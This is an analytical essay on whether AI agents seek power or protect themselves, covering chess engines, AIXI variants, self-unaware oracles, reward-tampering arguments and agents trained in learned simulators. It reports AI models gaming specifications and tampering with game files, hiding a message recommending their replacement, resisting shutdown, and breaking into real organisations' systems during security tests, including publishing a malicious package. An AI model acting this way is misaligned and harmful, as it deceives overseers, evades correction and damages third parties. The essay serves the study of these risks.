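In one programmer's anecdote, a chess engine seems to gain power on the board to serve an unusual goal. About eight years before telling the story online, the programmer modified Stockfish, a leading engine, to reward it for each step its king took up the board. With a shallow search, the engine moved its king forward immediately. With a deep search, it mostly attacked the opponent first and advanced the king late in the game, when that was safer. This annoyed the programmer, who had wanted fake games that made an absurd early king march look brilliant.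 The modified engine also seemed to put little weight on keeping pieces other than its queen.

The engine seems to have attacked to help its king advance, since a king can walk further when fewer enemy pieces can stop it. But the programmer, who did not remember the details clearly, recalled that checkmate still counted as infinitely valuable. A deeper search also finds more checkmates, so the engine may sometimes have attacked simply to win. Someone else asked whether other parts of the evaluation had outweighed the reward for advancing the king. To find out, someone would need to make the engine value only the king's advance, with no value for checkmate, then record when the king sets off in many games at different search depths.

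### An ontology of chess or of nature

*Against Instrumental Convergence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, led to a dispute about whether a chess program is a counterexample to Bostrom's thesis. One commenter suggested that the thesis applies to any agent that imagines possible futures, prefers some of them, and plans how to reach those. The post's author replied that a chess program could imagine winning and search for ways to do it, but that its search would cover only chess moves, and so would never turn up plans like drugging its opponent or acquiring more computers.

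Gram Stone, another commenter, answered that believers in the thesis would expect this program to show instrumental convergence within chess, often carrying out subplans that are useful in many other chess plans. On this view, the program differs from unsafe programs because it has "an ontology of chess" and they have an ontology of nature. An ontology here is the set of things and events a program uses to describe the world.

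The post's author had two objections. First, Bostrom's Riemann machine converts the Earth into computers, and Bostrom would presumably predict the same for a chess program whatever its ontology. Second, if the problem were so easy to solve, it wouldn't be interesting.

The first objection fails. The Riemann machine uses the Earth because its model includes the Earth and what the machine could do with it. The author was only guessing at what Bostrom would say about chess, and if Bostrom did predict this for a program whose tree holds only chess positions, he would be wrong. The second objection is stronger. Chess has a short and complete set of rules, and someone who wants only good chess moves loses nothing by confining the search to them. But people also want AI to run businesses and develop medicines, and no such list of rules covers everything that matters in those tasks. The author had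 already conceded that restricting the search isn't a reliable safety measure in the real world. So Gram Stone is right about why chess programs are safe, but that explanation doesn't show how to make a more useful system safe.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, goes further than Gram Stone. It argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so by definition the program can't pursue them outside it. It adds that imagining a wider search space begs the question, since if we taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill people, we shouldn't be surprised if it later killed its opponent. The argument is correct for an engine with a fixed tree. But the drone example concedes Omohundro's point for a machine with a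 wider model, and he never limited his claim to ordinary chess engines. The argument from definition is also weaker for MuZero, because its designers didn't define the states it searches.

A later LessWrong post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, denies that these programs are even trying to win. They don't look for more games to play, set traps for weaker opponents or object when the other side makes an illegal move. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its warnings about advanced AI, disagreed, saying that chess systems do pursue goals and are safe because they have very few possible actions. People could list all the outputs in advance and check that none of them would kill everyone. The post's author thought that the narrow training mattered more for safety than the number of outputs.

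A program with a small set of actions can still plan around its own shutdown, although having few actions limits the harm it can do. Suppose one line of play wins 90% of the time but takes another sixty moves, while a second wins 75% of the time and takes only ten. There is a 30% chance that a caretaker will turn off the power for the night before the longer line is finished. An ordinary engine doesn't account for the caretaker, so it chooses the longer line. A program whose model included the caretaker would put the longer line's chance of winning at 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, and choose the shorter one.

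Both programs have the same moves available, and neither can touch the switch. As with the machine and its off switch, they choose differently because only one of their models includes the coupling. If the second program could also message the caretaker, it might have a reason to do so.

### Language models that tamper with the game

A language model learns mainly from text, so its picture of a chess game is very different from a chess engine's. Its training text covers chess, but also computers, files and the people who run tests. In 2025, Palisade Research told language-model agents to beat a chess engine, and some tampered with the game instead of playing it.

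*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a similar experiment with noughts and crosses, in which the models could change the files that ran the game. Their opponent was a program that played perfectly. No legal moves can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, so a search through the legal positions would find no way to win. When models cheated, they most often altered the record of the board. Less often, they tried to change the rules for deciding who had won or to weaken the opponent.

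When models were instructed not to lose, they often left the game rather than make a move that might lead to defeat. Omohundro's robot would do almost the opposite. Its goal is to win as many games as possible, so it has to keep running, but an agent that only needs to avoid losing can do that by stopping. Even when a system represents the game as a program on a computer, its goal determines whether it has a reason to keep going.

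The language models in these experiments also had tools that a chess engine lacks. An engine on the same computer, with permission to change the same files, would still return a chess move, because changing a file isn't one of the actions in its search tree. But a language model that could submit only legal moves couldn't tamper with the board either, however well it understood the software. So we can't tell from comparing the two how much of the tampering came from the language models' wider model of the world and how much from their wider choice of actions.

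Turner, writing as TurnTrout, criticises the idea that instrumental convergence is purely a fact about the space of possible plans. He argues that we need a view about how an AI will tend to select its plans in order to predict bad outcomes. Altering the board file would have the same effect whether an engine or a language model did it, but only the language model is at all likely to consider it. Whether it does it depends partly on its training.

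*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Specification gaming means scoring well by doing something the developers or users didn't intend. The earlier board-game experiments each used a single toy setting, so the researchers built eight varied ones, including customer service, sales and programming. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but the file for one article was empty. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

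Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured the effect of training by comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further in reasoning, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, the increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Both models in each pair faced the same tasks, so different tools can't explain the increase. Greater competence explains some of it, since the models without this training sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to exploit them.

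AlphaZero's training gave it no comparable opportunity. *Against Instrumental Convergence* notes that a version of AlphaZero that tried to get more computing power would have gained nothing from it in its simulated games and would most likely have lost to the original.

One of the eight settings gives the model a chance to prevent its own replacement, though none includes an off switch. The model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. One message, from a colleague, recommends a better email assistant. In the control version, the colleague recommends a better assistant for Slack, a workplace chat service, which wouldn't replace the model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measure how much more often the model hides the first message than the second. All the frontier models they tested gamed the specification in most of the eight settings, but this setting wasn't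 among the three with the highest average rates. The researchers interpret hiding the message as an attempt to get a good rating, and the test can't distinguish that from an attempt to stay in use.

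## Would the agent protect the computer it runs on?

A chess engine's search tree includes neither the computer that runs the search nor the room the computer is in. These omissions are separate, because an agent could model most of the physical world in detail and still not represent its own hardware as the source of its decisions.

Suppose a program runs a factory from a computer in room 12, and its task is to cut the electricity bill. Its model covers every machine, pipe and cable in the building, including the computer, which it represents only as a metal box that uses a lot of current. Nothing in the model links that box to the program's commands, so the program predicts that commands will keep going out whatever happens to the box. It may well switch off room 12, because it correctly predicts the saving but doesn't predict that the factory will stop receiving commands.

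An agent can also model its own hardware and almost nothing else. A program on a phone might model only the battery and the temperature of the processor. It would delay a heavy calculation to keep the battery from running out, which protects its own operation in a small way. But it would do nothing to stop its owner from dropping the phone in a lake, because its model doesn't include the owner.

Omohundro's robot represents the room and its own hardware, unlike a chess engine. Some current AI agents have resisted deactivation in adversarial tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, and some have tried to copy themselves to other machines. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes this to the pursuit of a goal combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct. If that is right, these agents are more like the robot than the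 chess engine, and an agent with the same goal and tools but no such awareness should show much less of this behaviour.

The agent needs very little of this awareness. The factory program would have a reason to spare room 12 once its model predicted that orders stop when the box loses power, and it could predict that without any concept of itself.

### AIXI and the anvil

Hutter's AIXI has much the same blind spot as the factory program. It is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions, and it gives shorter programs more weight. *Embedded Agency* sets out the calculation in one formula, which is easier to follow in two parts. The first part gives a weight W to each sequence x of observations and rewards that might follow a sequence a of actions:

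W(x | a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), added up over every program q that outputs x when it is given a

Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. If only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, and one is three bits longer, the shorter one has 8/9 of the weight.

The second part chooses the present action:

action = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ [R × W(x | a)]

R is the total reward from now until the last step. The first "max" picks the present action and the others pick the later ones. Each Σ sums over the observations and rewards that might come back at that step. The calculation works like a chess engine's search, except that AIXI averages over what the environment might send back instead of assuming the worst reply.

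Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to show what this leaves out. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and changes only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same material as everything else, so things in the world can alter her. AIXI is like Alexei. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division between mind and matter, because it treats its policy as fixed and assumes nothing in the environment can change it.

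*Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) describes a well-known consequence called the anvil problem, in which such an agent can't conclude that dropping an anvil on itself would stop it working, so it eventually drops one on itself.

The formula suggests that the blind spot is narrower than this. Every later action has a "max" in front of it, so AIXI's calculation assumes that it will still choose the best action at every future step, whatever the anvil has done to its processor. AIXI therefore can't represent the end of its own thinking. It can still represent the end of its rewards, because one of the candidate programs may send a reward of 0 at every step after the anvil lands.

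Whether AIXI avoids dropping an anvil on its own computer depends on how much weight it gives to programs in which its rewards then stop. Suppose AIXI controls a robot and expects a total reward of 10 if it leaves the anvil alone, while dropping the anvil on its own casing would earn an extra 1 immediately. Suppose also that it is considering only two programs, one in which rewards stop after the drop and one in which they continue. If the first has weight p, dropping the anvil is worth 11 − 10p, so AIXI drops it when p is below 0.1. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If the first program is three bits longer than the second, p is 1/9 and AIXI leaves the anvil alone, but if it is four bits longer, p is 1/17 and AIXI drops it. AIXI can't tell from its past rewards which program is right, because both fit them equally well until the anvil lands. It could learn from seeing anvils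 crush similar robots, but only if the programs that best fit those observations also link what happens to those robots to AIXI's own inputs.

An agent is harder to include in its own model than other objects are. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it knows it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of 0, and the usual formula for the expected result of taking the $10 divides 0 by 0. They also describe an agent that looks for proofs about what each choice would yield. With enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a false premise implies anything. An agent that represents its own hardware could make a similar mistake about the effects of protecting it.

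### The process that delivers the reward

AIXI considers every computable world, including some that contain a computer, a wire that carries the reward, and a person who decides what to send along it. It can therefore represent the physical process that delivers its reward, even though it can't represent its own thinking. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) explains that this is dangerous because an agent that took over the world and neutralised everyone who could interfere could set its own reward to the maximum. The paper introduces BoMAI, a variant of AIXI that is meant to lack this ambition.

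*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) turns this into a general argument about advanced agents. The argument rests on six assumptions, which we can apply to the box-packing robot that could rewire its reward counter. Two hypotheses fit everything the robot has experienced. The box hypothesis is that its reward depends on how many boxes it packs, and the counter hypothesis is that its reward is whatever the counter reads.

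The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. A person in the robot's position would think of the counter, so the robot would too. Some critics object that an agent could understand this and not care. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because it would change what he wants. Cohen has replied with the case of an agent that plays a series of new video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out from its rewards what counts as success, so it must be trying to find out where reward comes from. This is a good reply for agents that keep learning new tasks from reward, but a weaker one for a system that has finished training, which may pursue whatever goals the training left it with.

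The next three assumptions are that the agent understands what it could gain or lose by learning more and acts rationally on that understanding, that it has no strong bias towards the box hypothesis, and that it gives up little by testing which hypothesis is true. In the earlier robot example, a rewired counter reads 5 at each step instead of 1. Packing from the start is worth 10, while rewiring first and then packing is worth 45 if the counter hypothesis is true and 9 if the box hypothesis is true. Rewiring is therefore better if the robot gives the counter hypothesis a probability above 1/36, or about 2.8%.

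The two remaining assumptions are about what happens after the test. The first is that an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably do anything that nobody can find a theoretical reason to rule out, including securing the counter permanently. The second is that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win, including one against people who want to repair the counter. Once the reward is at its maximum, the agent can gain only by making it more certain to stay there, and it can always use more energy for that. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete us for resources like energy and leave us none for growing food.

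The assumption about bias fails completely for an agent whose hypothesis class covers only its domain. The class doesn't contain the counter hypothesis, so that hypothesis has a probability of 0. Evidence can't raise it, because learning only multiplies the probability by some factor. The agent also lacks human-level hypotheses about anything outside the domain, but the zero probability is enough to block the argument. It leaves the robot with no reason to run the test, however little it would lose by doing so.

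A strong bias against a hypothesis gives less protection than assigning it zero probability. An AIXI-like agent that has only seen chess positions would favor a program that describes a chessboard and rewards wins, because it is much shorter than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that records wins. Cohen agrees that the assumption would probably fail for such an agent. But if the longer program needs only 20 extra bits, it still has a probability of about one in a million. With rewards like the robot's, a test would then be worthwhile for an agent that looks about 260,000 steps ahead, if it had an action that could carry out the test.

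Cohen doesn't expect many advanced agents to stay inside a narrow domain. He mentions AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. People had to notice that solving this self-contained problem would be useful in the real world. A very advanced AI could find such problems better than we can, so its owners would gain little by confining it to one. He also expects developers to build agents on ready-made models of the real world. This forecast seems reasonable, but it is about what people will build, so the exception for narrow agents still holds.

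An agent of the kind Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe would protect the counter, its power supply and whatever else keeps it working. The agent may have no reason to protect the processor for its own sake. But if the processor and the counter share a power cable, the agent would resist anyone who tried to cut the power, since that would also stop the counter.

### Oracles that don't represent themselves

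Failing to model itself is a defect in an agent that runs a factory, but it might make an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, safer. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes (2019) proposed an oracle that learns to predict a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet, with a model that gives no special status to the oracle itself. It might learn from news stories about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, but it would never connect that project with its own calculations. To find a cure for cancer, its users would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, then test that treatment themselves.

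Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it is a physical calculation could not manipulate, deceive or try to preserve itself. He accepted that its answers could still do harm. If asked how cancer might end, for example, it might describe a promising treatment but leave out that the treatment starts a plague, which would end cancer by killing everyone. He thought follow-up questions would reveal this, because an oracle with no stake in the outcome would have no reason to mislead anyone.

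Success would complicate later questions, because once newspapers reported the cure, the oracle would start to model the famous machine in Mexico as it models everything else. If its users then wanted a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most likely scenario might be that scientists ask the machine in Mexico, and the answer would depend on what the oracle expected that machine to say. Byrnes suggested asking instead for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle.

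The main objection in the comments was that nobody can build a self-unaware oracle. One commenter pointed out that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training a system to predict well would tend to produce the self-model that Byrnes wanted to avoid. The commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe, but added that "we have no idea how to do this". Another commenter, who had worked for an advertising company, doubted that anyone could remove all traces of the oracle from its data. The company had anonymised its records to the legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people.

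Byrnes agreed that cleaning the data would be very difficult. He wanted to leave the data alone and keep the system's record of its own operations out of its world model. For example, programmers could label some variables as self-knowledge and others as part of the world model, then verify that the program never mixes them. This would stop information from flowing directly into the world model, but the system could still infer facts about itself from the data. Rubi and Johannes agree with Byrnes in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an oracle unaware of its own existence would be preferable, but they warn that it might infer its existence from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

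Byrnes originally wrote that any system that takes in data, runs a fixed calculation and returns an answer is self-unaware, but he later marked this as wrong. He also withdrew his claim that Solomonoff induction is a clear example. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that weighs programs by length, as AIXI does, but takes no actions. Byrnes realised that it selects a program to do the predicting, and that this program might represent itself. At the end of the discussion, he was still unsure whether a strict separation was possible in a powerful system. He also did not expect the idea to work for agents. He wrote that an agent built without a self-model would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour accordingly.

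A further comment identifies the problem more accurately as the way a system chooses its outputs. A system that chose its words for their predicted effects would be an agent, whether or not its memory contained the sentence "I am running on this computer." Adding that sentence to a predictor's memory wouldn't make it an agent. An oracle could therefore know a great deal about its own hardware and still be safe from this danger, as long as it picks its answers without considering their effects.

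Rubi and Johannes call this kind of oracle consequence-blind. They think it would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it. Even a consequence-blind oracle could make self-fulfilling predictions. If people trust its forecasts of share prices, those forecasts can affect the prices. To predict tomorrow's prices accurately, the oracle must therefore predict its own forecast, which in turn depends on what it expects the prices to be. It might settle on a forecast that comes true because people believe it, even though it didn't choose that forecast for its effects.

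SilentCal's proposal would make the oracle certain that none of its actions can affect the world it observes or its own internal state. It would write correct answers because that is its goal, but it would expect nobody to read them. If it accidentally took over other people's computers and they sent back the result of a long calculation, it couldn't conclude that it had caused this. It would probably decide instead that a machine just like it exists somewhere in the world. It might work out how that machine could escape, but it would see no point in trying the same thing itself.

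SilentCal labelled the idea "likely wrong" and pointed out several weaknesses. The oracle might reason that it and the imagined machine should act alike, and so carry out the escape on that machine's behalf. SilentCal thought this unlikely, because an attempt would use up computing time and the oracle would expect nothing in return. The belief also wouldn't prevent harmful answers, which people would still read and act on. And it wouldn't restrain a system that tries things at random and repeats whatever works, since such a system doesn't need to believe that its actions have effects. SilentCal worried that the oracle might build a subprogram of this sort. The proposal therefore seems to need an AI that chooses by explicit calculation from its beliefs, and whose subprograms do the same.

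### Versions of AIXI that model themselves

Just as AIXI can't model itself, it can't model a world that contains a second AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, points out that the standard guarantees don't apply in such a world, because they assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the same limitation prevents AIXI from considering itself part of its environment, and the framework of Meulemans and colleagues addresses both problems by letting the agent reason about worlds that contain other universal agents.

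Researchers at MIRI had earlier found another way to close the gap. Their reflective AIXI has a larger hypothesis class that includes programs that can consult a special kind of oracle, and an agent as powerful as reflective AIXI fits in that class. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but say it is seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

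Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct change, joint AIXI, which treats its own actions and inputs as a single sequence that the same rules might explain. They consider one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward equals the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule. But the proof assumes an adversary chooses the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. If they rescale its probabilities to always add up to 1, it does learn any environment without randomness. These results are about prediction and don't show whether joint AIXI would protect its hardware.

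Self-AIXI is more informative on this question. AIXI assumes it will make the best choice at every later step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its later choices from how it has acted so far, and plans only one step ahead. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

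This difference could give Self-AIXI a reason to protect its own program. Suppose someone offers a robot a reward of 1 if it lets them replace its program with one that acts at random. The robot would earn 10 afterwards if it kept choosing well and 4 if it acted at random. AIXI values the offer at 11 and accepts, because it calculates as if it will keep choosing well even after the replacement. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would act at random afterwards, it values the offer at 5 and refuses.

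Self-AIXI may struggle to learn this in time, however. Wyeth and Hutter note that it starts by assuming the agent and the environment are independent, so watching someone reprogram other robots would teach it about the world but not about its own future choices. It would have to learn about those from its own behaviour after an earlier replacement. Joint AIXI doesn't make this assumption, so in principle it could learn from the other robots.

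*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues for a stronger conclusion, that Self-AIXI seeks power partly for empowerment itself and not only to secure future reward. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine what it later observes. Given two regions with the same short-term reward, an agent that seeks empowerment would prefer the one where it has more control.

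The paper's mathematics doesn't seem to establish this. It shows that as Self-AIXI learns, the gap between its prediction of its own actions and the best policy shrinks to zero, which the paper treats as maximising empowerment. But an agent in a cell with only one possible action can predict itself perfectly and has no control. Better self-prediction would lead to more control only if the agent had some further reason to leave the cell. The convergence result also requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose hypotheses cover only a chessboard and not the room containing its computer.

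## What happens when a plan made for a simulator is carried out in the real world?

A planner picks the action with the best predicted result, but the actual result depends on the environment. The machine that left its off switch unguarded did worse than it predicted because its model left out something real. A model can also include a means of control that doesn't exist in the environment, and the agent may build its whole plan around it.

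### An agent trained inside its own simulator

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a program to play Take Cover, a task set in the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player must dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts is above 750.

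The program practised in a simulator that Ha and Schmidhuber had built out of neural networks. They first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture of the game into 64 numbers. A second learned to use those numbers and the player's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, to survive as long as possible in the world these networks predicted.

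In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some games. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller made it vanish by moving in a certain way. This gave the controller a kind of power over the monsters in the simulator. It has no such power in the real game, so it gets hit if it relies on these movements there.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for this. The networks had learned from random play, so their predictions were poor in situations that random play rarely reaches. Training could lead the controller into those situations. The controller could also read the second network's internal memory, which is like giving a player access to the variables inside the game's software.

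Their remedy was to make the simulator less predictable. The second network assigns probabilities to several possible next states, and the simulator draws one of them at random. A setting called the temperature (τ) controls how often it draws an unlikely one. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a 10% chance that a monster fires. A temperature of 1 leaves that chance unchanged, and 1.3 raises it to about 16%. At 0.5 it falls to about 1.2%, and at 0.1 to about one in 3.5 billion.

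Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each 100 times in the real game. The figures after the ± sign measure how much the scores varied.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
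| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature survived almost to the end in the simulator but did no better than random movement in the game. At that temperature the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had no incentive to learn to dodge fireballs, just as the machine had no incentive to guard a switch that its model omitted. The vanishing fireballs are a different failure, because in that case the model includes the danger but also a false way of controlling it.

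At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the game than in the simulator. The simulated fireballs moved more erratically than real ones, and tricks that depended on the network's mistakes were harder to find. At 1.30, the simulator was too difficult to learn much from, and the average score in the game fell, though scores varied much less. The best setting depends on the task, and Ha and Schmidhuber could find it only by trying the controllers in the real game.

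### Why planning tends to find a model's mistakes

The controller could find errors without looking for them because any search for the best predicted result favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose an agent compares plans that are all truly worth 10, and its estimate of each is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the best-looking of ten plans, it will expect about 11.5 on average. With a thousand plans, it will expect about 13.2, but it gets 10 in both cases. The model is equally accurate each time, but searching more plans widens the gap between the predicted and actual results. In real models, similar plans tend to share the same errors, which weakens the effect.

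The same thing can happen to an agent's estimate of its own power. Suppose there are two rooms like those in Turner and colleagues' map, with rewards again drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The left room has two states in which the agent can stay, and the model includes both. The right room has only one, but the model includes four. In the model, the right room has a POWER of 4/5 and the left has 2/3, so most reward functions favour going right. In the environment, the right room has a POWER of only 1/2, so an agent that goes right to gain power ends up with less than it would have had on the left.

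Simulators written by hand have the same weakness. A 2018 collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues describes a program from the 1990s that evolved ways to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some of its solutions braked hard enough to tear a real aircraft apart, but they got perfect scores because the force was too large a number for the computer to store and registered as zero.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 more anecdotes, argues that the process that produces these exploits also produces discoveries. One of its examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat Lee Sedol in a game in 2016 with a move so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, which worked because its practice games used the real rules of Go. The carrier program also found a solution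 that had a high predicted value and that no person would have suggested, but its simulator was wrong about force. Someone who sees only a plan and its score often can't tell whether it is a discovery or an exploit.

### Learned simulators in 2025 and 2026

Learned simulators have become much better since 2018. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play and practice inside its own model, without playing the game during training. Qwen-AgentWorld, released in June 2026, can predict what a computer terminal will display after a command, so an agent can use it to check a command before running it.

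*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) examines what happens if the simulator's prediction is wrong. In its opening example, an agent is trying to delete old files from a project. The simulator assumes that a variable contains the location of the project folder, as it would on the servers where programmers often run such scripts. On the agent's actual machine the variable is empty, so the command deletes system programs instead.

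Imgrund and colleagues tested Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model on 700 short scripts, with 100 in each of seven categories designed to cause mistakes. They ran each script in an isolated environment for up to 30 seconds and checked whether each model had predicted its exact output and its exit code, a number that indicates whether the script succeeded. Qwen-AgentWorld got 91% of the exit codes and 48% of the outputs right, while Code World Model got 77% and 23%.

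Both models did worst or nearly worst on outputs that depend on something outside the script. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 5% of these correctly and Code World Model 11%. One script checked the state of a network connection called "eth0". Both models predicted that it was working, because computers usually have one, but the test machine had no connection by that name. The connection is an outside variable that affects the script's output, and the models guessed its state.

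The errors also tend to be optimistic, which makes them dangerous. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right exit code for 97% of the scripts that finished normally, but for only 49% of those that ran out of time or memory. For Code World Model the figures were 88% and 1%. When Imgrund and colleagues allowed an hour for each script, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. An agent that relies on such a model will too often run commands that fail. A pessimistic model would only cause the agent to skip some commands that were safe to run.

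These percentages don't measure how often an agent would exploit the errors. Imgrund and colleagues chose scripts they expected to be hard, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. A small mistake in the predicted text may also not affect a plan. They were also testing errors an attacker could cause, and no agent searched the models for plans that looked better than they were. But the results show that such errors are common enough for a planner to come across.

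Better models will avoid some simulation errors. Imgrund and colleagues think that developers could fix the models' trouble with long repetitive output, for instance, and Qwen-AgentWorld already ignored most of the misleading instructions they had planted in the scripts. Other errors will remain, because no program can determine for every possible script whether it will finish, and a model cannot learn from training whether a particular machine has a particular network connection today. The researchers also propose countermeasures, but expect them only to limit the damage.

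A simulator can at least represent its uncertainty. One script ran three processes at once, each writing one letter, so the letters could arrive in any order. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted a single order and gave a reason for it. A simulator that assigned probabilities to the possible orders, as Ha and Schmidhuber's does to future states, would give an agent some warning that a plan depended on luck.

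For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest another remedy: let the agent act in the real environment, record what happens, retrain the model on the new data and repeat. This corrects the mistakes that the agent relies on, because a trick that fails in the real game becomes part of the training data. But the agent has to carry out the bad plan at least once before the model can be corrected. That does no harm in Doom, but in a company's computer system it could mean that system files are lost.

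### Tests that reached real organisations

The command that deletes system programs is based on a wrong assumption about which machine it will run on. In 2026, language models that were supposed to attack imaginary companies in security tests broke into real ones.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In each test, the model was asked to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computers and told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm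 that built the tests.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which couldn't find the information and then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran during the hour or so it was available. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into other organisations' systems while looking for it. It stopped when it recognised that one of the organisations was a real company.

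Anthropic added a fourth incident on 9 September, after finding test runs that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times, and during the run it broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. By the time it added this incident, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

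Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. Kumari also mentions a similar incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark.

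### What the models took to be real

In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If the models did believe this, they resembled the controller in Take Cover, which performed badly because its actions suited the world it had learned about rather than the one it was in.

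In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only about 1% of cases. The model could recognise real systems, but it interpreted the evidence differently once it was committed to a plan.

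Anthropic also changed parts of the record and reran the model from there. In one experiment, it added signs that the internet was real when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package as planned, and in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated way to publish it.

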